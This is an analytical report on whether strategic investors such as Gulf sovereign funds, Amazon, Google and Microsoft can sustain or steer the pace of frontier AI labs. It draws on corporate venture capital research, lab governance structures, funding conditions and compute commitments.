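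Patterson's claim about replacements looks too strong for the boom of 2026, when Anthropic's offering alone drew nearly $500 billion of orders. But she is describing what happens when money is short, and the other buyers might be gone in a slump. Estimates of the Gulf's importance also vary widely. Jack Selby, head of the investor Peter Thiel's family office, put Middle Eastern money at 25% of all capital going into AI. That figure almost certainly excludes the large technology companies' own spending, since five of them spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, while the three Gulf funds in the table with published figures invested $22.9 billion in AI and digital projects. The Gulf's share of start-up funding is certainly higher than those totals suggest.

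López is more hopeful, but with conditions. He told Semafor in the spring that overseas investment would probably slow if the war dragged on. He said ADIA and Kuwait's fund might have to support government budgets, while others, Mubadala in particular, could look for bargains. He cited PIF's behavior during the pandemic. In 2020, when oil was very cheap, Saudi Arabia moved $40 billion of its reserves to PIF, which bought shares in companies such as Boeing and Disney after the market crashed and sold many of them within months. PIF would struggle to repeat this now because it has less government money behind it and more debt.

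Patterson and López both wrote about the war, and neither forecast what would happen if AI valuations halved. The table applies their reasoning to that case.

| If AI valuations halve | Oil is cheap | Oil is dear and exports flow |
|---|---|---|
| Patterson's reasoning | Funds bring money home, and labs have to borrow from nervous lenders | Surpluses keep flowing to the United States, so the danger is much smaller |
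| López's reasoning | Some funds cover deficits, while Mubadala and a few others buy selectively | Most funds have cash, and more of them look for bargains |

The two disagree mainly about what would happen if oil were cheap. López's forecast fits the record better on this, because the four states differ so much. Saudi Arabia would probably cut its foreign investments and protect Humain. In September 2026 it pledged $15 billion for AI at home while cutting spending on golf and on Neom, its planned desert city. Abu Dhabi could keep buying, and Qatar might too. Zangana thinks Qatar values American AI investments partly for the technology it can bring home, though the war has left it with less to spend.

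Even if Gulf funds were willing to buy at a lower price, their money wouldn't necessarily keep a lab racing. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could raise $40 billion by selling a stake of about 3%. At half that valuation it would have to sell more than 6%, and buyers with the Barclays deal in mind might also demand guaranteed interest. The existing owners might prefer to slow down than accept those terms. If MGX put its entire $10 billion for the year into OpenAI, the company would still have to cut costs or find $30 billion elsewhere.

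High oil prices would make Gulf money both more plentiful and more important to the labs. They tend to raise inflation and interest rates, which would make data center loans more expensive just as lenders were losing confidence in AI. Suppliers would be short of cash for the same reason as the labs. Abu Dhabi might then be the only large investor whose income had risen, and it could set terms that the labs refused in 2026.

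## Whether corporate investors tolerate losses longer than financial ones

Most of the labs' strategic money comes from companies, not states. Frontier labs are too few and too young to show how long a company will keep funding a lab that disappoints it. But companies have been buying stakes in start-ups since the 1960s, and economists have compared thousands of those investments with those of independent venture funds. Corporate investors seem to stay with a failing start-up slightly longer than venture funds do, but they tend to give up investing in start-ups altogether much sooner.

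### How economists measure patience

An investor's patience shows when a company does badly. *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) therefore measures venture investors' tolerance by the average time they kept funding projects that eventually failed. An investor whose three failed projects received money for one year, two years and four and a half years has a tolerance of 2.5 years. Companies that had tolerant investors when they went public were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for start-ups with a high risk of failure.

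The measure covers only companies that failed, so it leaves out struggling companies that patient investors rescued. It would also score managers as very tolerant if they kept funding a failing company out of embarrassment rather than patience. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, noted that corporate venture managers were often unwilling to write off bad investments because a failure would hurt their reputations. The investor's motive hardly matters for the AI race, since the lab gets the money either way.

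The economist Gustavo Manso explained in 2011 why tolerance can encourage innovation. Suppose a familiar method earns a start-up $5 million a year for two years. A new method has a 30% chance of earning $20 million a year and otherwise earns nothing in the first year, in which case the founder can return to the familiar method for the second. Over the two years, the new method earns $15.5 million on average, compared with $10 million for the familiar one. But a founder who expects to lose funding after one bad year has a 70% chance of losing it with the new method, and will probably choose the familiar one. Manso concluded that investors who want innovation should tolerate early failure and pay well for later success. In the soft-budget models, by contrast, the same leniency attracts poor projects.

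### Evidence that corporate investors stay longer

*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) offers the most direct comparison and gives reasons to expect companies to be more patient than independent funds. An independent fund normally has to wind up within about ten years, while a corporate unit has no fixed end date and can ask its parent for more money. Managers of independent funds typically keep 20% of the profits. Most corporate units pay their managers a salary and bonuses instead, so those managers have less to gain from moving money quickly to a better prospect.

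Using Tian and Wang's measure, the study found that corporate investors funded their failed ventures for 2.62 years on average and independent funds for 2.46 years, a gap of about two months. The medians were less than one month apart. Adjusting for the investors' experience and specialization, industry, and year widened the gap to between three and a half and four and a half months.

The start-ups with corporate money also produced more patents. Among 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004, the 462 with at least one corporate investor had 27% more patents in the three years before listing and 45% more in the four years from listing, although they were younger and less profitable. In a wider sample that included start-ups that never listed, the two groups had similar numbers of patents before their first investment, but the corporate-backed group had more afterwards.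 Among start-ups that investors eventually wrote off, however, corporate money made no significant difference to patents, so any benefit to innovation from the extra months did not show up in the patents of companies that failed.

*Investment, Duration, and Exit Strategies for Corporate and Independent Venture Capital-Backed Start-Ups* (Guo, Lou and Pérez-Castrillo, 2015) covers only successes, in a sample of 4,311 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1980 and 2004 and later went public or found a buyer. Those with a corporate investor raised $52 million on average and took 1,938 days to get from the first investment to the sale or listing, compared with $26 million and 1,642 days for the others.

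That gap of almost ten months is weak evidence of tolerance, because these start-ups all succeeded. Start-ups with corporate money also went through more funding rounds and had nearly twice as many investors, and the gap mostly disappears once Guo and colleagues allow for these and other differences. After that adjustment, corporate money added only about 18% to the sum invested and had no significant effect on the time to exit. Adjusting for the number of rounds may hide some patience, however, since an investor that stays longer will usually pay for more of them. *Venture capital activities under uncertainty*, which covers American and British investors, also links corporate money to larger sums and longer investments.

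A company may mind a start-up's failure less than a financial investor does because it can still use the start-up's technology or rehire its founders. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, found that failed start-ups with corporate investors held a relatively large share of their patents in fields where the parent company had none. Parents were more likely to build on a failed start-up's patents when these contained technical knowledge new to them. In a theoretical paper, De Bettignies and Chemla argue that a corporate investor also has an advantage in rehiring or refinancing the founders of a failed venture.

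Neither finding implies that a corporate investor will delay a failure. If a cloud provider could hire a lab's researchers and use its methods after a collapse, that would reduce the provider's losses from funding the lab for another year, but also its losses from letting the lab fail now.

### More patience, or slower projects

Corporate investors might fund failures for longer because they choose projects that take longer to fail. Suppose every investor gives up on a failing drug company after three years and on a failing software company after two. If drug companies made up 62% of corporate investors' failures and 46% of independent funds' failures, the average time before giving up would be 2.62 years for corporate investors and 2.46 for independent funds. Chemmanur and colleagues found these same averages, but in this example all investors are equally patient with the same kind of company.

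Corporate investors seem to choose different companies than financial investors do. In Chemmanur and colleagues' data, they preferred younger companies at earlier stages, in industries that spend heavily on equipment and research. Gompers and Lerner, whose data end in 1994, instead found that corporate investors bought into slightly older companies at later rounds. The preference may have changed over time, or the two databases may cover different companies.

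Chemmanur and colleagues dealt with this problem mainly in their work on patents. They matched each listed company that had corporate money with similar-looking companies without it, and they tracked start-ups before and after their first investment. Both tests suggest that corporate investors helped cause the extra patents, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out selection. Their comparison of patience is less protected against selection. It controls for broad industry differences but not for the qualities of each project, so a corporate investor that picks the slowest projects within an industry would still look patient.

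Another of their results suggests that the choice of industry matters a lot. Among matched pairs of companies, the one with more tolerant investors tended to have more patents. When both companies had to come from the same industry and year, this link shrank by about two-thirds for patents before listing and about three-quarters for patents afterwards, and was only weakly significant.

Guo and colleagues tried to correct for selection by first estimating which start-ups were likely to attract corporate money, using facts such as the share of local venture investment that came from companies. They then used that estimate to adjust for differences they couldn't observe. After the adjustment, a start-up with corporate money was about 9% less likely to exit at any given moment, but this result too was only weakly significant. The first step gave clearer evidence that start-ups were more likely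 to get corporate money when companies in their industry had plenty of cash, which supports the view that strategic money is fragile.

Tian and Wang report that their result doesn't come from tolerant investors picking more promising start-ups. This supports the link between tolerance and innovation, but it doesn't show that companies are more tolerant than funds. No study has observed the same project with both kinds of investor, which would require assigning investors at random. The true difference in patience is probably between zero and about four months.

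### Why corporate programmes end sooner

A start-up also needs its investor to keep investing. An independent fund's backers are bound by contract to supply the money they committed, but a corporate venture unit usually depends on its parent's goodwill, and a new chief executive or a bad year can lead the parent to close the unit.

Gompers and Lerner compared the lifetimes of 855 corporate and independent investors active between 1983 and 1994. They called a corporate programme strategic if at least half its investments were in the parent's own lines of business. In the table, "possible time" is the time from an investor's first investment to the end of 1994.

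| | Independent funds | All corporate programmes | Strategic corporate programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of investments | 43.5 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Average years from first to last investment | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Share of possible time spent active | 72% | 35% | 56% |

After adjusting for when each programme started, the authors found that the strategically focused ones lasted about as long as independent funds. Many of the unfocused ones stopped after one or two investments. This supports the view that strategic investors stay, but the authors suspected that the focused programmes might also have paid their managers better and given them more freedom. They had no data on pay or freedom, so they couldn't tell whether these or the strategic focus explained the difference.

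Good returns didn't always keep a corporate venture programme open. The copier company Xerox set up a venture unit in the late 1980s that earned roughly 56% a year, while the average independent fund begun in 1989 earned about 14%. Xerox still closed the unit in 1996, before its planned ten years were up, and replaced it with one under tighter corporate control.

*The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2020) offers an explanation for such closures. It covers 381 venture units started by publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2006. Half lasted about four years or less. Companies tended to start a unit after their own research had weakened. A one-standard-deviation fall in a company's new patents raised its chance of starting a unit that year by about 26%, and a similar fall in how often others cited its patents raised it by 34%. Companies tended to close the units when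 their own research recovered.

Bad managers might cause both the weak research and an expensive new venture unit. To check this, Ma isolated the part of the decline that came from a company's older knowledge becoming obsolete, and the pattern remained. Neither start-up failures nor changes of chief executive explained the closures. This suggests that companies are fairly tolerant of losses on their stakes but stop investing when they no longer need what the start-ups know. Since the sample spans the dot-com boom and crash, some closures probably also came from a shortage of money.

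Gompers and Lerner find that strategic programmes last, but mainly in comparison with other corporate programmes. In their data, even the strategic ones averaged only 4.4 years between their first and last investments, which is close to Ma's figure. Their finding therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Ma's account of venture units as temporary.

Start-ups and their other investors know that a corporate backer may leave. *Startups: Will Your Corporate VC Ditch You Too Soon?* describes research on 3,109 American start-ups and 183 corporate investors between 1995 and 2010, in which a corporate investor's record of commitment eased the fear that it would pull back.

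### Corporate investors in past downturns

More than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies tried venture investing in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The market for new listings collapsed in 1973, and the typical programme from that period closed after four years. Companies came back in the 1980s, and at their peak in 1986 they managed $2 billion, nearly 12% of all venture capital. After the stock market crash of 1987, independent funds struggled to raise money, but companies retreated further. By 1992 a third of the corporate programmes had gone, and companies' share of venture capital had fallen to 5%.

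The dot-com crash followed the same pattern on a larger scale. American companies put roughly $15 billion into start-ups in 2000 and less than $2 billion in 2002, a drop of almost 90%. Venture investment as a whole fell by about 80%. Companies and venture funds had both overinvested, so the steeper corporate drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies were less patient. But a start-up that counted on its corporate backer to stay when others left would usually have been disappointed.

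Corporate investors held up better in the next two slumps. Between 2008 and 2009, corporate and total venture investment in the United States both fell by roughly a third or more. Companies then returned quickly, and by the end of 2011 they accounted for 15% of venture investment, about twice their long-run average. Higher interest rates brought another slump after the 2021 boom. Global Corporate Venturing (2024) counted 3,894 funding rounds with a corporate investor in 2023, down 27% from 5,339 a year earlier, while venture investment worldwide fell by 30%. Moor and Uong (2025) report in *How to Manage Corporate Venturing During a Downturn* that the corporate share of global venture funding stayed at 16% to 17% over the previous five years.

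These figures count rounds or dollars, and mostly combine new and existing investments. The totals could therefore fall even if companies kept supporting the start-ups they had already invested in and only stopped buying into others. A round also counts as corporate however little the company puts in. Surveys don't settle the question either. The units that answered SVB's *The State of Corporate Venture Capital* (2024) reported continued commitment despite the slowdown, but units that had closed couldn't respond.

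Corporate investors cut back more than financial investors in the slumps after 1987 and 2000, and about as much in 2009 and 2023. They did not keep investing at close to their old rate in any of the four slumps once financial investors had cut back. This is evidence against the idea that strategic investors would keep funding a whole industry through a bust, but weaker evidence about whether they would keep funding one favored company.

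### From start-ups to frontier labs

OpenAI's operating loss was about $3.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so two extra months of investor patience would cost roughly $7 billion, and four and a half months about $16 billion. That money might pay for another generation of models, but it wouldn't prolong the race by years. An individual investor can be far more stubborn than the average, as SoftBank was with WeWork.

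The reasons corporate investors are patient with start-ups may not apply to frontier AI labs. In the start-up studies, a salaried manager in a small venture unit often decides whether to keep funding a start-up, and the parent company may barely notice a loss. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is about a thousand times what the average corporate-backed start-up raised in Guo and colleagues' sample. The chief executive and the board make decisions of that size, and they have to explain them to shareholders. The ten-year limit on venture funds also matters less when a lab can raise money from asset managers that have no such limit, or list its shares as Anthropic did.

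Corporate investors also had a smaller role in the start-ups that Guo and colleagues studied. A company was the largest investor in only about 3% of them, whereas Amazon alone supplied 41% of OpenAI's March round. The remaining investors can often fill the gap when a minor investor leaves, but they may leave too if a lab's largest backer does.

However, few of these start-ups can have mattered as much to a corporate parent as OpenAI does to Microsoft, which gets about 11% of its revenue from the lab. Gompers and Lerner found that programmes close to the parent's business last longer, which suggests that cloud providers would stay longer than a typical corporate investor. Their main definition of a strategic link left out the parent's customers and suppliers, but including them gave similar results. None of their start-ups, though, had promised to buy $100 billion of the investor's products.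 Lucent's loans to its customers are a closer parallel in that respect, and they stopped when Lucent's own sales weakened.

If a single lab got into trouble while demand for AI stayed strong, its cloud provider would have the cash to help and a large contract to protect. The research gives some reason to expect patience in that case. It is a weaker guide to a general slump in AI, when the labs' main backers would all suffer at once. The start-up studies average over hundreds of parent companies in many industries, and a bad year for a drug company might be a good one for a chipmaker.

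Ma's results suggest that a cloud provider that invested in a lab because its own models were behind might also lose interest once they caught up. Google's behavior doesn't fit this pattern, since it promised Anthropic more money while its own Gemini models were among the strongest available. Better Gemini models don't make Google's sales to Anthropic less valuable. Microsoft, which needs OpenAI's models for its own products, seems more likely to behave like the companies Ma studied.

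Gompers and Lerner also found that corporate investors bought shares at valuations about 28% higher than independent funds paid for start-ups of similar age, stage and industry. If outside benefits explained this premium, it should have been largest for start-ups close to the parent's business, but it was no larger for them. Gompers and Lerner suggest that companies judge prices better in fields they know and overpay elsewhere. Cloud providers and chipmakers know AI well, which is a reason to doubt that they overpay by much for stakes in labs.

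Almost all this evidence is old. The main samples end in 1994 or 2004, before a few technology companies became rich enough to fund an industry. OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) argues that the earlier findings should be re-examined, partly because a small number of large corporations now dominate corporate venture investment in the most digital sectors. OECD researchers have built a database of nearly 4.5 million companies founded between 2000 and 2025. With records of individual funding rounds, economists could apply Tian and Wang's measure to AI companies that stalled after 2024 and compare how long cloud providers and venture funds kept funding them.

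One well-known company of this kind is Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection gave up competing at the frontier. Microsoft could easily afford to keep Inflection going, but it could get the people and the technology without doing so.

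## What power the investors have over how fast the labs move

Microsoft ended Inflection's part in the frontier race by hiring most of its staff, without needing votes or a board seat. Strategic investors have few formal rights at the larger labs, and there is no public record of one ordering a lab to speed up or slow down. An investor could still affect the pace if it can veto certain decisions, pays only when the lab meets conditions, supplies the lab's computing, or might skip the next funding round. So far, investors have mostly used this influence to get sales, access to models and a more profitable corporate structure.

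### Who votes at Anthropic

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have almost no votes. Their Class N shares carry a vote only where the law requires one, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public investors get one vote per share, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. The seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries the other 50.1% on most matters, and Anthropic can't dilute it by selling more shares.

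However, the founders don't choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had seen no explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's executives therefore probably set the company's pace unless the directors object.

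Public shareholders would gain power if the founders fell out or left. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose their share of the vote entirely once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. MGX, which bought ordinary shares in the public offering, would then have a small say, while Amazon would still have none. Even then, shareholders couldn't take over the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers.

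Investors may also be able to abolish the trust. According to a law paper described in Fortune (2026), a supermajority of them can do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the required supermajority grows over time. The trust agreement isn't public, so it's unclear how the rule works after the listing. If the founders' share counts toward the supermajority, outside investors can't reach it alone.

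Investors had more power before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that earlier versions of the company's charter required either this director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions. Four of seven directors make up only 57%, so the trust's appointees couldn't have made those decisions alone. Anthropic kept the list of decisions secret, and it may have had nothing to do with the pace of research. Spark Capital is also a financial investor, so this right is not evidence that strategic investors can buy a veto.

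### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's contracts

OpenAI's investors don't choose its directors either. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company in the October 2025 restructuring but appoints and removes the whole board. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

The committee doesn't make routine decisions, though. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, noted that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he should be less exposed to that pressure.

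Microsoft's power over OpenAI came from its contracts. According to GeekWire, until October 2025 Microsoft had first claim on OpenAI's computing orders, and OpenAI couldn't develop products jointly with other companies. In 2024 OpenAI executives reportedly complained that Microsoft was adding computing capacity too slowly, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to rent more from Oracle. In July 2025 OpenAI's plan to buy the coding company Windsurf for $3 billion fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's license would have covered Windsurf's technology.

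These are the clearest examples of a strategic investor affecting how fast a lab could move, and both times the investor hindered the lab. Microsoft appears to have been protecting its own business, not trying to slow AI down. But OpenAI might have moved even more slowly without the computing power Microsoft had supplied since 2019.

Cloud providers also learn a lot about the labs' plans. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the providers data on the labs' finances, model performance and future computing needs, and sometimes let them place engineers with the lab. A provider that knows when a lab needs more chips can guess when the lab's next big training run will start. This may help the provider's own AI team keep up, but it doesn't let the provider stop the run.

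### Money that depends on conditions

OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of investors getting a change by attaching conditions to their money. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. At the time, OpenAI capped investors' profits and a nonprofit controlled the business. In March 2025 SoftBank set a tighter deadline, under which it could cut its planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring on October 28, and SoftBank paid the rest of its part of the investment in December.

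The restructuring removed the caps on profits but left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI had planned in December 2024 to end that control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The deadlines probably hurried the restructuring, while state officials limited what it changed. OpenAI wanted a new structure anyway, so it's hard to say how much the deadlines mattered. None of the published terms set a pace for developing models, though the new structure helped OpenAI raise the money to go faster.

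Amazon's conditions might have affected the pace more directly. If one of the secret milestones for the last $35 billion of its investment required a certain capability, that condition would have rewarded OpenAI for speed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI [artificial general intelligence] gets reached". That doesn't quite rule out a payment that falls due when OpenAI reaches AGI.

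The other trigger was a stock market listing. OpenAI had filed for one only confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Amazon couldn't simply have refused to pay once a condition was met, because GeekWire found that either company could ask a court to enforce the deal.

A conditional promise to buy shares at a fixed price gives the investor little leverage while the lab's value is rising, and is most likely to rush the lab when its value is falling. At November's valuation, OpenAI could have sold Amazon's $35 billion of shares to others for about $50 billion, so missing a milestone wouldn't have hurt it much. If its valuation had halved instead, the same shares would have been worth $17.5 billion, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to meet the milestone quickly.

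The milestones in Amazon's deal with Anthropic are commercial, so Anthropic might meet them by selling more of its existing models.

### The next funding round

Investors can also pressure a lab by hinting that they may not invest again. Dario Amodei worried about this in his 2025 memo on Gulf money, but no such threat to a frontier lab has become public. In the best-known case of pressure in a funding round, the lab pressured its investors. OpenAI reportedly asked its new investors in October 2024 not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. It could ask this because investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. By 2026 many of its backers also owned Anthropic shares, so the request had little lasting effect.

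OpenAI's planned listing could give investors more influence. A scholar quoted by Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the October 2025 agreement because its structure was holding down the share price. A low price would put enough pressure on the company that public investors wouldn't need to make threats.

### Microsoft and the firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion by then, but it had no seat on the board and found out only minutes before the public did. Three days after the firing, Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow the two men, and Microsoft had assured the employees that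 it had jobs for all of them. Altman was back at OpenAI the next day, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

After OpenAI's board fired Altman, Microsoft could offer to hire the company's staff because it had the computing power, a license to OpenAI's technology, and the money to pay them. It had also reportedly paid only part of its latest investment in OpenAI, much of which was in cloud credits. The board had the authority to fire Altman, but if the staff had accepted Microsoft's offer, OpenAI would have had few employees.

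The board was also under pressure from people outside Microsoft. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the staff stood to lose the proceeds if the company collapsed. Other financial investors also wanted Altman back. The board might have given in even if Microsoft had only been a customer.

An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. The episode therefore doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that commercial interests will defeat a board that tries to slow AI down. It does show that an investor with no votes can help reverse a board's decision if the staff agree with the investor. Whatever class of shares they own, Amazon and Google could make a similar offer to Anthropic's employees. The offer would be much less of a threat if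 the employees themselves wanted a slower pace.

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

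*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay very substantial because American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay went further than investors had reason to expect, since Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's October filing as saying that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, which would be worth about $90 billion at the first day's closing valuation. Shareholders may have thought that better security was worth a short delay, or that the regulation Amodei proposed in the same essay would favor Anthropic. But weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption could have raised the price on their own.

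Amazon and Google made no known public comment on the delay. They had little reason to complain, since Anthropic still had to pay for the computing it had ordered. Anthropic could also use chips set aside for training to serve customers, at a time when it was buying extra computing power at high prices.

The case shows that Anthropic's leaders could delay a model by six weeks without a visible shareholder revolt. It is weaker evidence about a year's delay or a lab that needs money. Anthropic had completed the largest public offering in history 11 days earlier, so no investor could threaten it by refusing to fund the next round. By contrast, calls for an industry-wide slowdown had sent SoftBank's shares down sharply in September. Investors in a lab may accept a short delay that improves its product, while investors in its suppliers fear a general slowdown that would reduce orders.

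### Bills that arrive at any speed

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, slightly more than its run-rate revenue of $81 billion in October 2026. To make those payments and keep 40% of revenue for staff, other costs and profit, it would need revenue of about $150 billion a year. Its revenue would have to grow by about 85% even if every investor asked it to slow down.

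At the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic would get there in less than six months. It had about $131 billion in cash in October, and then raised about $117.5 billion more from its public offering and a private sale of shares to its suppliers. Together, these would cover the payments for more than two and a half years without any revenue. So Anthropic could easily meet its commitments after a six-week delay, but not if it permanently shrank to a small business.

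OpenAI has less room to delay. Spread evenly over eight years, its $388 billion of commitments to Microsoft and Amazon alone would cost $48.5 billion a year, nearly all of its annualized revenue as of September. If a delay drove customers away, OpenAI would soon be looking for more money.

A lab that owes fixed payments needs more revenue, which doesn't always require faster research. It could find new uses for the models it already has. But if customers switch to whichever lab has the best model, the lab has to keep up with its rivals to make those payments.

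The labs might have signed similar contracts without strategic investors, because computing capacity was scarce in 2026 and long contracts were cheaper than buying at short notice. Only the part of a commitment that a lab accepted in return for investment counts as the investor's influence. Still, the contracts give a cloud provider power as a creditor that it doesn't have as a shareholder. If a lab wanted to slow down for a year, it might have to ask its cloud providers to postpone the payments, and they could refuse.

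### Investors who own several labs

An investor with stakes in two labs may not want either to win customers from the other. Suppose one lab could spend heavily to release a model early, which would raise its value by $4 billion after the expense but lower its rival's by $10 billion because the rival would lose customers. An investor that owns 10% of only the first lab would gain $400 million, but one that owns 10% of both would lose $600 million, so it would prefer the lab to wait.

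The result can change if the investor also sells to the labs. The table assumes that OpenAI spends an extra $10 billion on computing to release the early model, and that the release hurts Anthropic. Amazon supplies $4 billion of this computing and keeps 39% as profit. A chipmaker sells $3.6 billion of chips and keeps 75% as profit. The chipmaker's stakes are invented, and amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

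| Investor | Change in value of stakes | Total if a fifth of its sales are extra | Total if all its sales are extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with 10% of OpenAI | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Fund with 10% of each lab | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Amazon, with 6% of OpenAI and 14.6% of Anthropic | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Chipmaker with 3% of each lab | −0.2 | +0.4 | +2.5 |

When computing is scarce and most of Amazon's capacity would sell anyway, Amazon is better off if OpenAI doesn't rush. When there is a glut, Amazon gains from the race even though it owns more of the lab that loses. The chipmaker gains from the race in both cases, because its stakes are small compared with its sales. State funds and asset managers with similar stakes in both labs have the clearest financial reason to want a slower race, but their stakes are usually too small to give them much influence.

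The argument also fails if AI models mostly attract new customers. If the rival in the example lost only $2 billion, the fund with 10% of each lab would gain $0.2 billion from the early release. But an investor in every lab would lose all its stakes in a catastrophe like the one in Gan's model, whereas each lab in that model counts only its own loss. That gives the investor a reason to want caution even when the labs aren't taking each other's customers.

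Economists disagree about whether shared owners weaken competition in practice. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that overlapping ownership had raised US airfares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found no such effect. The airlines' shared owners were also mostly large funds with voting shares, while Amazon has no ordinary vote at Anthropic.

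Google has the strongest reason of any investor to want Anthropic to slow down. It owns all of Google DeepMind but only 13.4% of Anthropic, so it loses about 87 cents for every dollar of value that Gemini loses to Claude. Yet it keeps investing in Anthropic and supplying it with computing power. Google may expect the two businesses to grow together, or it may think Anthropic would otherwise buy chips elsewhere and compete just as hard.
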